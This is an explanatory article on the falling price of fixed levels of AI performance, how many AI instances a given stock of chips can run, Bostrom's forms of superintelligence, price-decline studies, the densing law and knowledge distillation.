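# The falling cost of AI capability and the number of AI instances that can run at once

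## What do capability cost, AI instances and the routes past human level mean?

The cost of AI capability is the money or computation needed to get a given level of performance from an AI system. It has fallen quickly since 2023, while companies have bought far more of the chips that run these systems. Both trends raise the number of AI systems that can run at once. Some writers think that enough of these systems, or fast enough ones, would amount to something more capable than any person or organisation, even if each were only about as capable as a human. Others doubt it. People use "cost" and "copy" in several senses in this debate, and much depends on which sense is meant.

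### Tokens, inference and copies

Language models handle text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Companies that sell access to their models usually charge by the token, often with one price for input (what the customer sends) and another for output (what the model generates). Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI leaves this reasoning out of the answer but bills it as output, so a one-line reply can cost much more than its length suggests.

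Inference means running a trained model. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and inference applies those weights to new text. The *AI Inference Glossary* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, divides inference into "prefill", when the model processes the prompt, and "decode", when it generates the answer one token at a time. Each decoding step takes another pass through the model. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text on every pass, the machine keeps a record of it in memory, called the KV cache, which in most models grows as the text gets longer.

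A finished model is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with training it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, count this among the main advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and they stress that the operator can copy the memory state as well as the program. If a model has spent an hour working through a company's code, the operator can save its state and start twenty more copies from there, each retaining what the first had in memory. The operator can also pause the copies, store them and resume them a month later.

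An instance is one running stream of a model, working on its own task. It is a more useful unit than a copy because running another instance usually doesn't require a second file on a second machine. Many instances share the same weights on the same chips, though each needs its own chip time and its own KV cache. The lecture notes *token economics* (2026) divide the running cost into a fixed part and a part that grows with each instance. On every pass, the machine must read the weights from memory once, however many instances it is serving, while the arithmetic and the reading of KV caches increase with each instance. The cost per token, measured in chip time, is the time a pass takes divided by the number of instances in it (the batch size). A bigger batch spreads the cost of reading the weights over more instances, but it doesn't remove the cost of each instance's own arithmetic and cache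 reading. Running another instance therefore adds to the cost, even though copying a model is nearly free.

### Price, cost and computation

A claim that AI has become cheaper needs a fixed standard of performance, since the models on sale keep changing. The usual method is to choose a score on a test and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Suppose that in January only one model can answer half the questions on a science exam, at $10 per million tokens, and that by December a smaller model can do the same at $1. The price of that capability level has fallen tenfold, even if the January model still costs $10 and the best model available in December costs $30. Epoch AI, in *is a compute crunch coming*, expects the pattern to continue, with smaller and cheaper models soon matching today's frontier models, the most capable ones now available. A test score captures only part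 of a model's ability, so two models with the same score may differ a lot on work that the test leaves out.

"Price" can mean the price per token or the price per task. The price per task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives an example using OpenAI's GPT-5 in its newsletter, Gradient Updates. On software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, the model typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, such a task costs $1 to $10, compared with perhaps $50 to $100 for an hour of an engineer's time. OpenAI advises customers to compare models on representative tasks, because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them, and different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

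The seller's cost is what it spends to own, power, cool and operate the machines, and it differs from both prices. A seller may charge many times its cost, or less than its cost to win customers. Cost also depends on how the seller runs the machines. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a benchmark page for a family of open models, a million tokens on one of Nvidia's rack-sized systems cost about $0.06 when roughly 1,200 requests ran at once, and about $0.70 when only 27 did. The model and the type of chip were the same, so the twelvefold difference came from how many requests shared the hardware.

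Computation is the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out, measured in FLOP (one operation each). A model uses about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight it uses for that token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. According to *token economics*, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, has about 700 billion weights in total and about 37 billion active, so it uses roughly 74 billion FLOP per token. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which would mean 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Multiplying by the token counts above gives between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the hour-long software task. That is a sixtyfold range for one well-specified kind of task, which suggests how rough the larger calculations in this field have to be.

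The cost of AI capability and the number of AI instances that can run at once can change at different rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gains cut the cost of a unit of computation by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given workload by a factor of about 3. Together, these gains reduce a seller's computing cost about fourfold a year, rounding down. The prices they cite for fixed test scores have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, and competition between sellers accounts for some of the difference. A price cut that comes out of a seller's margin saves the buyer money but doesn't increase the number of instances the world's chips can run.

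### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the vocabulary that most writers still use for AI beyond human level. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his general definition of a superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms people at thinking in nearly every field they care about. It then quotes the three forms he thought a superintelligence could take.

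Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His example is a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a particular human brain, on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage from his book in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years, so the figure is about right for a mind that never stops.) The emulation is no cleverer than the person it copies. To the emulation, the outside world seems almost to have stopped. At 10,000 times human speed, a teacup that takes half a second to reach the floor would seem to fall for well over an hour.

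A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on this chapter of the book, describes companies, governments and academic fields as familiar collective intelligences. They are not superintelligences, because the definition requires performance far above that of any existing system, including them. A research organisation of many millions of human-level AI instances would qualify if it worked together well enough to far outperform every existing institution. Such a system improves when it gains members or better organisation, and it does best on work that divides into parts.

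A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Since no example exists, Bostrom explains it by analogy, saying it would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass other animals. The definition concerns what humans can do in practice. In principle, a person with enough paper and patience could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so "smarter" might seem to mean only "faster". But a calculation that would take a person longer than the age of the universe is beyond human ability in practice.

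Bostrom also separates what each form can do directly from what it can eventually achieve. The three forms differ in what they can do directly because they are good at different tasks. But any of them could, given time, work out how to build the others, and in that sense they can all eventually achieve the same things. This is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't establish how long building the others would take or whether the first system would be good enough at AI research to do it.

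"Past human level" can mean past one human or past very large groups of them, which is a much higher bar. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of a median individual on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that equalled a human expert in every field would fall between the two. They allow that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances, so their definition, like Bostrom's, can include a collective of many ordinary parts if the collective performs well enough.

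### How many workers a stock of chips can run

The link between cheap computation and Bostrom's forms is a division:

**number of workers = computing power available for inference ÷ computing power per worker**

A "worker" here is a human-equivalent AI worker, the amount of running AI that produces one person's daily output in a day. The number of workers can be higher or lower than the number of instances. For example, one instance that does three days' work in a day counts as three workers. The division can also be done in tokens, by dividing the number the chips can produce in a day by the number a day's work requires. Epoch AI used the token version to estimate that OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could run about 7 million such workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

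In a simplified example, a small cluster delivers 10²⁰ FLOP of useful work a day and runs a model with 100 billion active parameters, which needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If the model needs a million tokens to do one person's daily work, each AI worker needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a day, and the cluster can run 500 of them. If someone then produces an equally capable model with half the active parameters, the cluster's owner can use the saved compute in two ways.

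| | FLOP per day of human output | Instances | Pace of each | Days of human output per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 500 | human pace | 500 |
| Saving spent on number | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 1,000 | human pace | 1,000 |
| Saving spent on speed | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 500 | twice human pace | 1,000 |

Total output is the same in the last two rows. If the work is 1,000 unrelated one-day jobs, the owner has no reason to prefer either, since both finish in a day. If it is one ten-day job in which every step depends on the one before, the thousand instances at human pace still take ten days, while a single double-speed instance takes five. Spending the savings on more instances leads towards Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and spending them on faster instances leads towards his speed superintelligence.

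Hardware limits how smoothly speed can be traded for the number of instances. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that running an emulated mind twice as fast takes about twice the computing power but about the same memory, whereas running two separate minds takes twice as much of both. This favours running fewer minds faster. Today's language models instead favour running more instances, because instances share the work of reading the weights and none can get its next token before the machine finishes that reading. Reducing the arithmetic alone doesn't shorten this minimum time.

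A count of "human-equivalent" workers divides the available computation by the amount a model needs to match a day of human work. For a task the model cannot do, no such amount exists, so adding chips does not help. Epoch AI notes that its own figure of 7 million workers does not mean OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs, because current systems cannot do many tasks that people can, however much inference compute the systems use. The computation needed also varies among tasks a model can do. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would come to, but debugging may take it many more, so the same chips could do the work of many translators or of far fewer programmers.

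Most jobs mix tasks that a model can do with tasks that it can't. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still require people to become the bottleneck in such jobs, and a worker count doesn't show how severe that bottleneck will be. The count can also understate AI's economic effect, because it leaves out whatever AI systems can do that no person could. Epoch AI suggests that its method will give something closer to a lower bound on that effect as systems become able to do more of what people do.

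## How fast is the price of a fixed level of AI performance falling?

Companies seldom publish what it costs them to run a model, so most estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper are based on their published prices. The estimates range from about a fivefold drop a year to several hundredfold. Studies that cover many models and count the tokens each one uses mostly find average drops of 5- to 13-fold a year. Estimates of a hundredfold or more come from a handful of models and from abilities that were only months old.

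### From a price list to a yearly rate

Researchers take the price of the cheapest model that had reached the chosen score at each date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price over time. The slope gives the yearly rate of decline, because a price that falls by the same proportion every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

For example, one of the standards in data Epoch AI published in 2025 is GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in March 2023, answered 33% correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. Each model in the table was the cheapest yet to score at least 33%.

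| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

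The fitted price falls from $53.03 to $0.08 in 21 months, a factor of about 660, or roughly 40 per year. The actual first and last prices, $37.50 and $0.12, differ by a factor of only about 310, or 27 per year. The fitted line is steeper because it also has to stay close to the four prices in between. Both rates fairly describe the same six prices, so a difference of that size between two studies need not mean much.

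The fortyfold rate measures how quickly the price of weak performance on hard questions fell. A score of 33% is not far above chance, and by the end of 2024 the cheapest model that met that standard scored 53%.

### What the main studies found

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, includes the GPT-4 trend among many others. They applied the method to more than one score on each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and users' votes comparing chatbots. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the trend.

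In Epoch AI's fitted prices, the slowest declines, at about ninefold a year, were for matching the performance of versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already cost only $2 to $3.25 per million tokens in 2023. The fastest, at 900-fold a year, was for matching GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of May 2024, on GPQA Diamond. That estimate uses only four models released within seven months, the last of them Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. Seven months is too short to establish that the price will fall 900-fold in a year, let alone keep falling that fast. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not persist.

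Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* compares only the starting and ending prices of GPT-3.5-level performance. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of more than 280-fold, which averages about twentyfold a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole test rather than comparing prices per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest price any provider offered at the time. The prices come from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks models and their prices. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and for GPQA Diamond they include 138 prices for 93 models.

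With that many models, they didn't need to pick a single passing score. They used a regression that allows for differences in score:

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t**

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the natural logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, so the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

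The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The 90% confidence interval for the GPQA Diamond rate is 2.4 to 11.5. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, prices fell 11.7-fold a year, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, the estimate is 4.7, based on only 13 usable prices. Its interval is 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall in price. The headline range of 5 to 10 is therefore based mostly on science questions and competition mathematics.

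With every model included again, the rates dropped to 3.8 on GPQA Diamond, 7.0 on the mock AIME and 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The paper suggests that many developers were trying to make their models faster, or better at something these tests don't measure. The higher rates apply to a buyer who cares only about reaching a given test score at the lowest price.

The most recent large study is *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the average price fall in the study as about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The study uses data since 2023 from five tests, listed in Pplware's Portuguese news article *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*: GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, chess puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles, and the three easier levels of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.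 Emberson and Roodman also count the tokens each model uses and assume that the buyer always moves to the cheapest model that is good enough.

If the price falls 47% every quarter, a job that costs $100 today would cost $53 after three months, $28 after six, $15 after nine and about $8 after a year. After two years it would cost about 60 cents.

The rate of decline varied by task. According to Pplware, costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games, which compounds to between 7- and 9-fold a year, and by 50% to 52% on the mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold. Prices also fell unevenly over time, so a budget that assumed a steady 47% drop each quarter would have been badly wrong in most quarters. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes long plateaus on GPQA Diamond between sudden drops, and a FrontierMath price that barely moved between 2025 and 2026 before collapsing in the middle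 of 2026.

In the study's own example, the price fell faster than the average of 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from the first half of 2025, cost about $0.30 per GPQA Diamond question. Within about eighteen months, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's small models, reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. (The score was 75% of the way from guessing to perfection, or 81.25% of answers correct.) At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in that time.

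Emberson and Roodman also compare AI with older technologies. The logarithm of AI's price has fallen about four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing did between 2001 and 2025, and about six times as fast as that of computing did between 1940 and 2001. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the other series track the market prices of fairly uniform products, while "thought" covers many services that keep changing. The AI series is also only three years long.

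### Checks with other measures and tests

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a passing score. It measures the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that charges 10 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per correct answer. A model that charges only 2 cents an attempt but succeeds one time in twenty costs twice as much per correct answer, 40 cents. The measure assumes that checking an answer costs nothing, which is reasonable in mathematics and less so in most office work. Gundlach and colleagues quote the paper's yearly rates of decline as factors of 24.5 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 3.23 on the harder AIME of 2024. The two rates differ almost eightfold, even though they come from one team using one method on two mathematics tests.

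Coding tests suggest faster falls, but the estimates are unreliable. On Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, ordinary least squares gives a halving time of about 2.4 months for the cost of a fixed score, or roughly 31-fold a year. This method treats all the scatter in the data as errors in cost. Treating it as errors in the dates shortens the halving time to one month, or more than 3,000-fold a year, and splitting the error between the two gives 1.4 months, or about 365-fold. The data are too few or too scattered to support a rate, since the choice of regression changes the annual figure about a hundredfold. The test also has a short history and lacks results for many small, cheap models that could probably reach the lower scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a longer record, gives halving times of a similar order.

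### Why the rates disagree

How fast the price falls depends heavily on how long a level of performance has been available. Averaged over their five tests, Emberson and Roodman found that the price falls by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reaches a level, and by 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year in the top band and only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. The GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o trends in Epoch AI's earlier study also fit this pattern. A study that mostly follows newly reached levels will therefore report a much higher rate than one that follows older levels, even if both measure correctly.

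Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* concludes that the cost of producing the capability may therefore be falling more slowly than its price. Tom's Hardware takes the drop from 66% to 32% as a possible sign that progress is slowing, but the drop reflects how long ago a level was first reached, not the calendar year. A level that a model first reached in 2026 could still be getting cheaper at the faster rate.

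Estimates also depend on whether a study measures the price of tokens or the cost of running a whole test. The choice matters especially for reasoning models, because they get more answers right when users spend more on running them, as the recorded talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains. Gundlach and colleagues price whole tests, and they list this first among the reasons their rates of price decline are lower than Epoch AI's.

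The choice of measure probably isn't the main reason, though. Epoch AI had already compared the two measures on six of its trends, in a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words. The largest gap was for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold. That twofold difference is too small to bring hundreds down to ten. Gundlach and colleagues' data also starts in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and includes nearly ten times as many models per test. These differences seem more important, although reasoning models only became common near the end of Epoch AI's data, and the gap between the two measures may have widened since.

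Price declines measured over a few months can imply very high annual rates. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, relays a comparison of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from about four months later. At very high reasoning settings, both scored 51 on an index that combines several tests. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20, a 12.5-fold difference. If the price fell that much every four months, it would fall almost 2,000-fold in a year, but one pair of models gives no reason to expect that. The comparison also leaves out how many tokens each model used.

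Luna's price was also unusual because OpenAI cut it after the model went on sale. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Luna's input price was originally $1, the same as Anthropic charges for Claude Haiku 4.5, and that OpenAI reduced it to 20 cents. Developers rarely change the price of a proprietary model, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data. Nearly all the measured decline comes from new models undercutting old ones, so a customer who stays with an old model usually saves nothing. The lowest price therefore falls in steps as cheaper models arrive, and the measured decline is faster if a study ends just after one of these steps than if it ends just before.

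List prices are also a poor guide to the seller's costs. A seller's costs can fall for months while its price stays the same, and a seller can cut a price by 80% without cutting its costs by nearly that much. According to Willison's post, one round of engineering work reduced serving costs by 20%. Gundlach and colleagues removed offers priced at zero, which they took to be promotions, but their data still includes any prices that are above zero and below cost. They also removed price rises, most of which they attributed to cheap hosts dropping old models. That is defensible for tracking technical progress, but customers who depended on those hosts did end up paying more.

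Developers may also tune cheap models to the public tests, which would make the tests cheaper to pass without making much other work cheaper. Emberson and Roodman looked for signs of this. According to Tom's Hardware, some of their tests include random elements that make it harder to prepare a model for them, and costs fell faster on the tests without such elements. That is some evidence of tuning, but tuning is unlikely to explain most of the decline, since costs fell at least sevenfold a year even on the games, where the decline was slowest. Emberson and Roodman also warn that a good test score is not the same as useful work, and none of these studies measures how quickly the cost of a finished piece of ordinary office work has fallen.

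### Which rate to use

A 13-fold annual decline is probably the best single figure for estimating when an expensive new ability will become affordable, because it accounts for the number of tokens a model uses and includes the most recent models. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it would cost about $80 a year later, though much of the saving might come all at once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* relies on this kind of decline to argue that high running costs may not hold back a new ability for long. For abilities that have been on the market for years, a 2- to 5-fold annual decline is a safer estimate, because their prices have already lost any premium they once carried.

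These rates don't predict what a company will spend. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on the average price that American businesses pay. It fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents by early September, a drop of 41%. At that pace the price would fall about threefold in a year, though this may overstate the decline because March was the peak. The average also doesn't hold performance fixed, so it falls when businesses switch to weaker models. Some were switching, and frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. A company that always uses the best model available may see its costs rise, as the cost of running record-setting models did in the data of Gundlach and colleagues.

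Estimating how many AI workers a given set of chips can run requires a lower rate than the 13-fold annual price decline, which also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about threefold a year remains after allowing for both. For its estimate of efficiency alone, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) averages their 3.22 for GPQA Diamond with three other measures, giving it half the weight. The 90% interval around 3.22 is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8, but the choice of rate matters more than the interval. Over two years, a rate of 3.22 implies that the same chips could run about ten times as many workers at a fixed level of ability, while using the 13-fold price decline would give 169 times as many.

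## Why does the same capability get cheaper, and what does distillation contribute?

The price of a fixed level of AI capability falls because chips do more computation per dollar, software gets more tokens out of each chip, smaller models reach scores that only large ones used to reach, and sellers accept thinner margins. Their effects multiply. The largest factor seems to be algorithmic progress, meaning better models and better software for running them, at about threefold a year. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is part of that progress, but existing estimates don't measure its contribution separately.

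### Splitting the price fall into its causes

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate costs from profit margins. The developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Hosts compete to sell the same product and can't charge much more than it costs them. Falling prices for open models should therefore mostly reflect falling costs. Prices fell faster when the data included closed models, and the researchers attribute the difference to shrinking margins. They then used an older Epoch AI estimate to remove the contribution of better chips, and treated what remained as algorithmic progress.

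| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Thinner margins | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper computation | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |

On each test, the effects of the three causes multiply to give the total fall in price. The price of the open models alone fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME, which is why the estimates of algorithmic progress are so similar.

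The margin figures look less reliable. They show margins shrinking twice as fast on one test as on the other, which is odd because sellers charge the same price per token for mathematics and science questions. Different models set the record prices on the two tests, which could explain some of the gap. But closed developers may also have improved at mathematics faster than open ones, in which case the method counts some of their technical progress as thinner margins.

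The choice of chip factor changes the estimate of algorithmic progress only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues treat the Epoch AI estimate as a 30% yearly fall in cost, a factor of 1.43, although the title of the work they cite describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise their estimate of algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5, and using Epoch AI's newer, faster figure of about 1.49 would lower it to 3.1.

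The choice of models matters more. The threefold rate comes from open models that improved on earlier ones in either price or score. Across all the open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the improvement in chips alone, so a typical open model didn't get more efficient at this test. The 90% intervals are also wide, from 1.4 to 7.9 on the mock AIME.

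In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removed the effect of hardware in another way, by comparing the prices that hosts charged in mid-2025 for old and new models. All the models were running on hardware from the same period, so newer chips couldn't explain why the newer models were cheaper. A regression on all the models showed prices falling three- to fourfold a year. When the researchers tracked only the record-low prices within bands of test scores, the fall was about twelvefold a year.

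Measurements of energy use suggest slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency on fixed hardware, which they describe as similar to their own result. But that gain covers the period from 2023 to 2025, or only about 1.8-fold a year if the period was two full years. Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate, but twofold would not be surprising.

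### Chips, precision and serving software

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power an average dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sell in large numbers therefore count for more than a very efficient chip that few companies buy.

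The performance per dollar of AI chips grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025, Blackwell's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, Nvidia's previous main AI chip. Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much, but that figure overstates Google's advantage because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's own margin.

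The series covers new purchases, but a company's costs depend on everything in its data centres. A company that bought most of its chips in 2023 gains little from better chips until it buys them. The series also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, and real workloads may run far slower.

Storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision, called quantization, is a separate saving. Each weight is a number that a computer can store in 16, 8 or 4 bits, with fewer bits giving a rougher value. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so at 4 bits the machine reads only a quarter as much data on each pass. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's measured performance. Any saving from quantization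 therefore comes on top of the 49%. Further savings of this kind are limited, because a seller that has already gone from 16 bits to 4 can halve the precision only twice more before reaching a single bit.

Serving software makes better use of the same chips and weights. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model needs fewer passes when it accepts the drafted tokens. Grouped-query attention shrinks the KV cache by letting groups of attention heads share its entries. Gundlach and colleagues class both methods as ways to lower the cost per active parameter rather than the number of active parameters. Their estimate of algorithmic progress includes these two methods, along with quantization and better request scheduling, but they give no separate figure for either of the two.

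### Smaller models with the same scores

A smaller model that gets the same score is cheaper to run on any chip. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this saving with a ratio they call capability density:

**density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters**

A model's effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. Two curves are used to estimate this number. The first, fitted to a family of small reference models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters, shows how prediction error falls as the models grow. The second, fitted to larger models, shows how test scores rise as the error falls. A model's test score can then be converted to a prediction error using the second curve, and that error to an equivalent size using the first. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter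 reference model, its density, the ratio of effective to actual parameters, is 3.

Meta's Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model a tenth of its size would have scored at least as well. By late 2024 the densest open models had reached about 3. Across 29 open models, the highest available density doubled about every 3.3 months. The team later published an extended analysis in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covering 51 models with data up to April 2025. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, density in the extended analysis doubled every 3.5 months, or grew about elevenfold a year.

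Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Llama-3 was trained on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. The developer pays once for the longer training run, then saves on every token the model produces.

They also found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance halved about every 2.6 months. Over a year, the price fell 25-fold while density rose 12-fold, which leaves a factor of about two for everything else. They credit better serving systems, but that factor also includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner margins, so software alone probably contributed less.

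The densing law finds an elevenfold yearly gain from smaller models, while Gundlach and colleagues find a threefold gain from all algorithmic progress. The figures differ partly because the densing law counts parameters and ignores how many tokens a model uses. Its tests use base models, which haven't had the further training that produces long reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of running the whole test, so a model with a fifth of the parameters saves nothing if it writes five times as many tokens.

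The definition of density also exaggerates recent gains. Effective size is calculated using a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. With that little data, even a very large reference model can't get its error below a certain floor. As a modern model trained on 15 trillion tokens approaches that floor, its effective size grows without limit, even if it is only slightly better than the model before it. Developers may also have trained on questions like those in the tests, a problem that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge is unsolved. The threefold rate is safer for estimating how many more instances the same chips can run.

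### How distillation works

A developer can make a small model more capable by training it for longer or on better examples. Distillation provides better examples. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form. The paper starts from the observation that a trained model's probabilities contain information that its top answer leaves out. A model that identifies a photograph as a BMW also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between them carries information about what the objects look like.

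A classifier produces a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

**pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)**

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Suppose a teacher model classifies images only as 2, 3 or 7. Its raw scores for a handwritten 2 with a curled tail are 10, 4 and 1, because the image looks a little like a 3. For a 2 with a straight diagonal stroke, the scores for 3 and 7 are swapped.

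| Training target | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, both images | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher, curled 2, T = 1 | 99.74% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Teacher, curled 2, T = 5 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Teacher, straight 2, T = 5 | 68% | 11% | 21% |

The correct label is the same for both images, so the student can't learn from it how they differ. At a temperature of 1, the teacher's probabilities for the two images differ so little that the difference has almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 5, the difference is about ten percentage points, and the student learns which other digit each image resembles.

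The student trains on a weighted sum of two penalties:

**loss = w × T² × CE(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − w) × CE(correct label, student at 1)**

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal from the teacher by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies the teacher term by T² to restore it. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's probabilities.

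They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because the small network had none of the usual protections against overfitting when it trained alone.

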